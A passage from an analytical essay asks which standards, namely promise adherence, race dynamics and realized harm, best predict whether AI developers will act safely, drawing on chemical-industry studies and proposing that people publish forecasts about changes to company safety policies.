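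Both studies concern individuals and strangers, so their findings may not apply to a company with lawyers, investors and a succession of managers. Still, they suggest that an executive who talks about things the company will never do may win more trust than one who talks about weighing consequences, even if the two would behave identically. Observers reassured by the first executive should check what the company did the last time one of its commitments conflicted with something it wanted to do.

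### What carries over to AI

A few lessons from other industries probably apply to AI developers, because those lessons depend on how companies and their managers respond to incentives. Bad behavior predicts more bad behavior of the same kind, and companies keep promises more reliably when doing so is in their interest or someone is watching.

The index covers nine companies, but a researcher would need about 85 to have a good chance of detecting a moderate correlation of 0.3 between grades and conduct. Counting decisions instead of companies helps less than it seems, because decisions by the same company resemble each other. Suppose eight companies each made 20 costly safety decisions that outsiders could see, for a total of 160. If the correlation between decisions by the same company were 0.3, the 160 cases would contain as much information as about 24 independent ones, because 160/(1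 + 19 × 0.3) ≈ 24.

AI also changes faster than chemical plants do. Chatterji and colleagues show mathematically that a rater should rely mostly on past outcomes if these stay similar from year to year. A plant that leaked last year usually has the same pipes this year, but a developer's next model may be able to do things that none of its earlier ones could. The developer's harm record is therefore a poorer guide, and the quality of its management, which KLD was worst at measuring, ought to count for more.

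The chemical studies also had measurable outcomes. American plants had to report their toxic emissions every year, and King and Lenox thought an investigation like theirs would be almost impossible in many other industries. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran had data on 304 serious accidents. AI developers report no common measure of harm, and none has caused the kind of catastrophe their frameworks address. Even a standard that predicted chatbot scandals very well could be useless for predicting such catastrophes.

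| Standard | What it can help forecast | Evidence from other industries | Evidence from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Adherence** | Whether a company will keep similar promises | Fairly good for past compliance; poor for merely having a code or joining a program | Weak: a few episodes, mostly at one company |
| **Counterfactual impact** | Nothing that anyone has tested | None | None |
| **Race dynamics** | Which promises companies will weaken, but not which company is safest | Indirect: promises last longer when they suit the company | Weak, but skeptics who used it were right about the pause |
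| **Realized harm** | More harm of the same kind | Strong for pollution and penalties | Weak for common harms, and almost none for catastrophes |

On this evidence, realized harm is the best predictor of safe conduct where harm is frequent and someone measures it. For the decisions that matter most in AI, which require sacrifice from the developer, its record of keeping promises is more useful, provided that observers ignore easy promises and give broken ones more weight than kept ones. Race dynamics can then help identify which of the remaining promises are at risk of being broken. This ranking is a judgment based on a handful of AI cases and some studies of factories, and a few more years of data could easily overturn it.

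People could start collecting that data now by recording forecasts. In its summer 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute recommends that Anthropic restore its commitment to pause, that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override its Safety Advisory Group, and that Google DeepMind establish who has the authority to make safety decisions. All of these changes would limit what executives can do, and outsiders could check most of them by reading the next version of each policy. People who favor different standards could each use theirs to estimate the probability of each change, publish the estimates, and compare Brier scores in a year.
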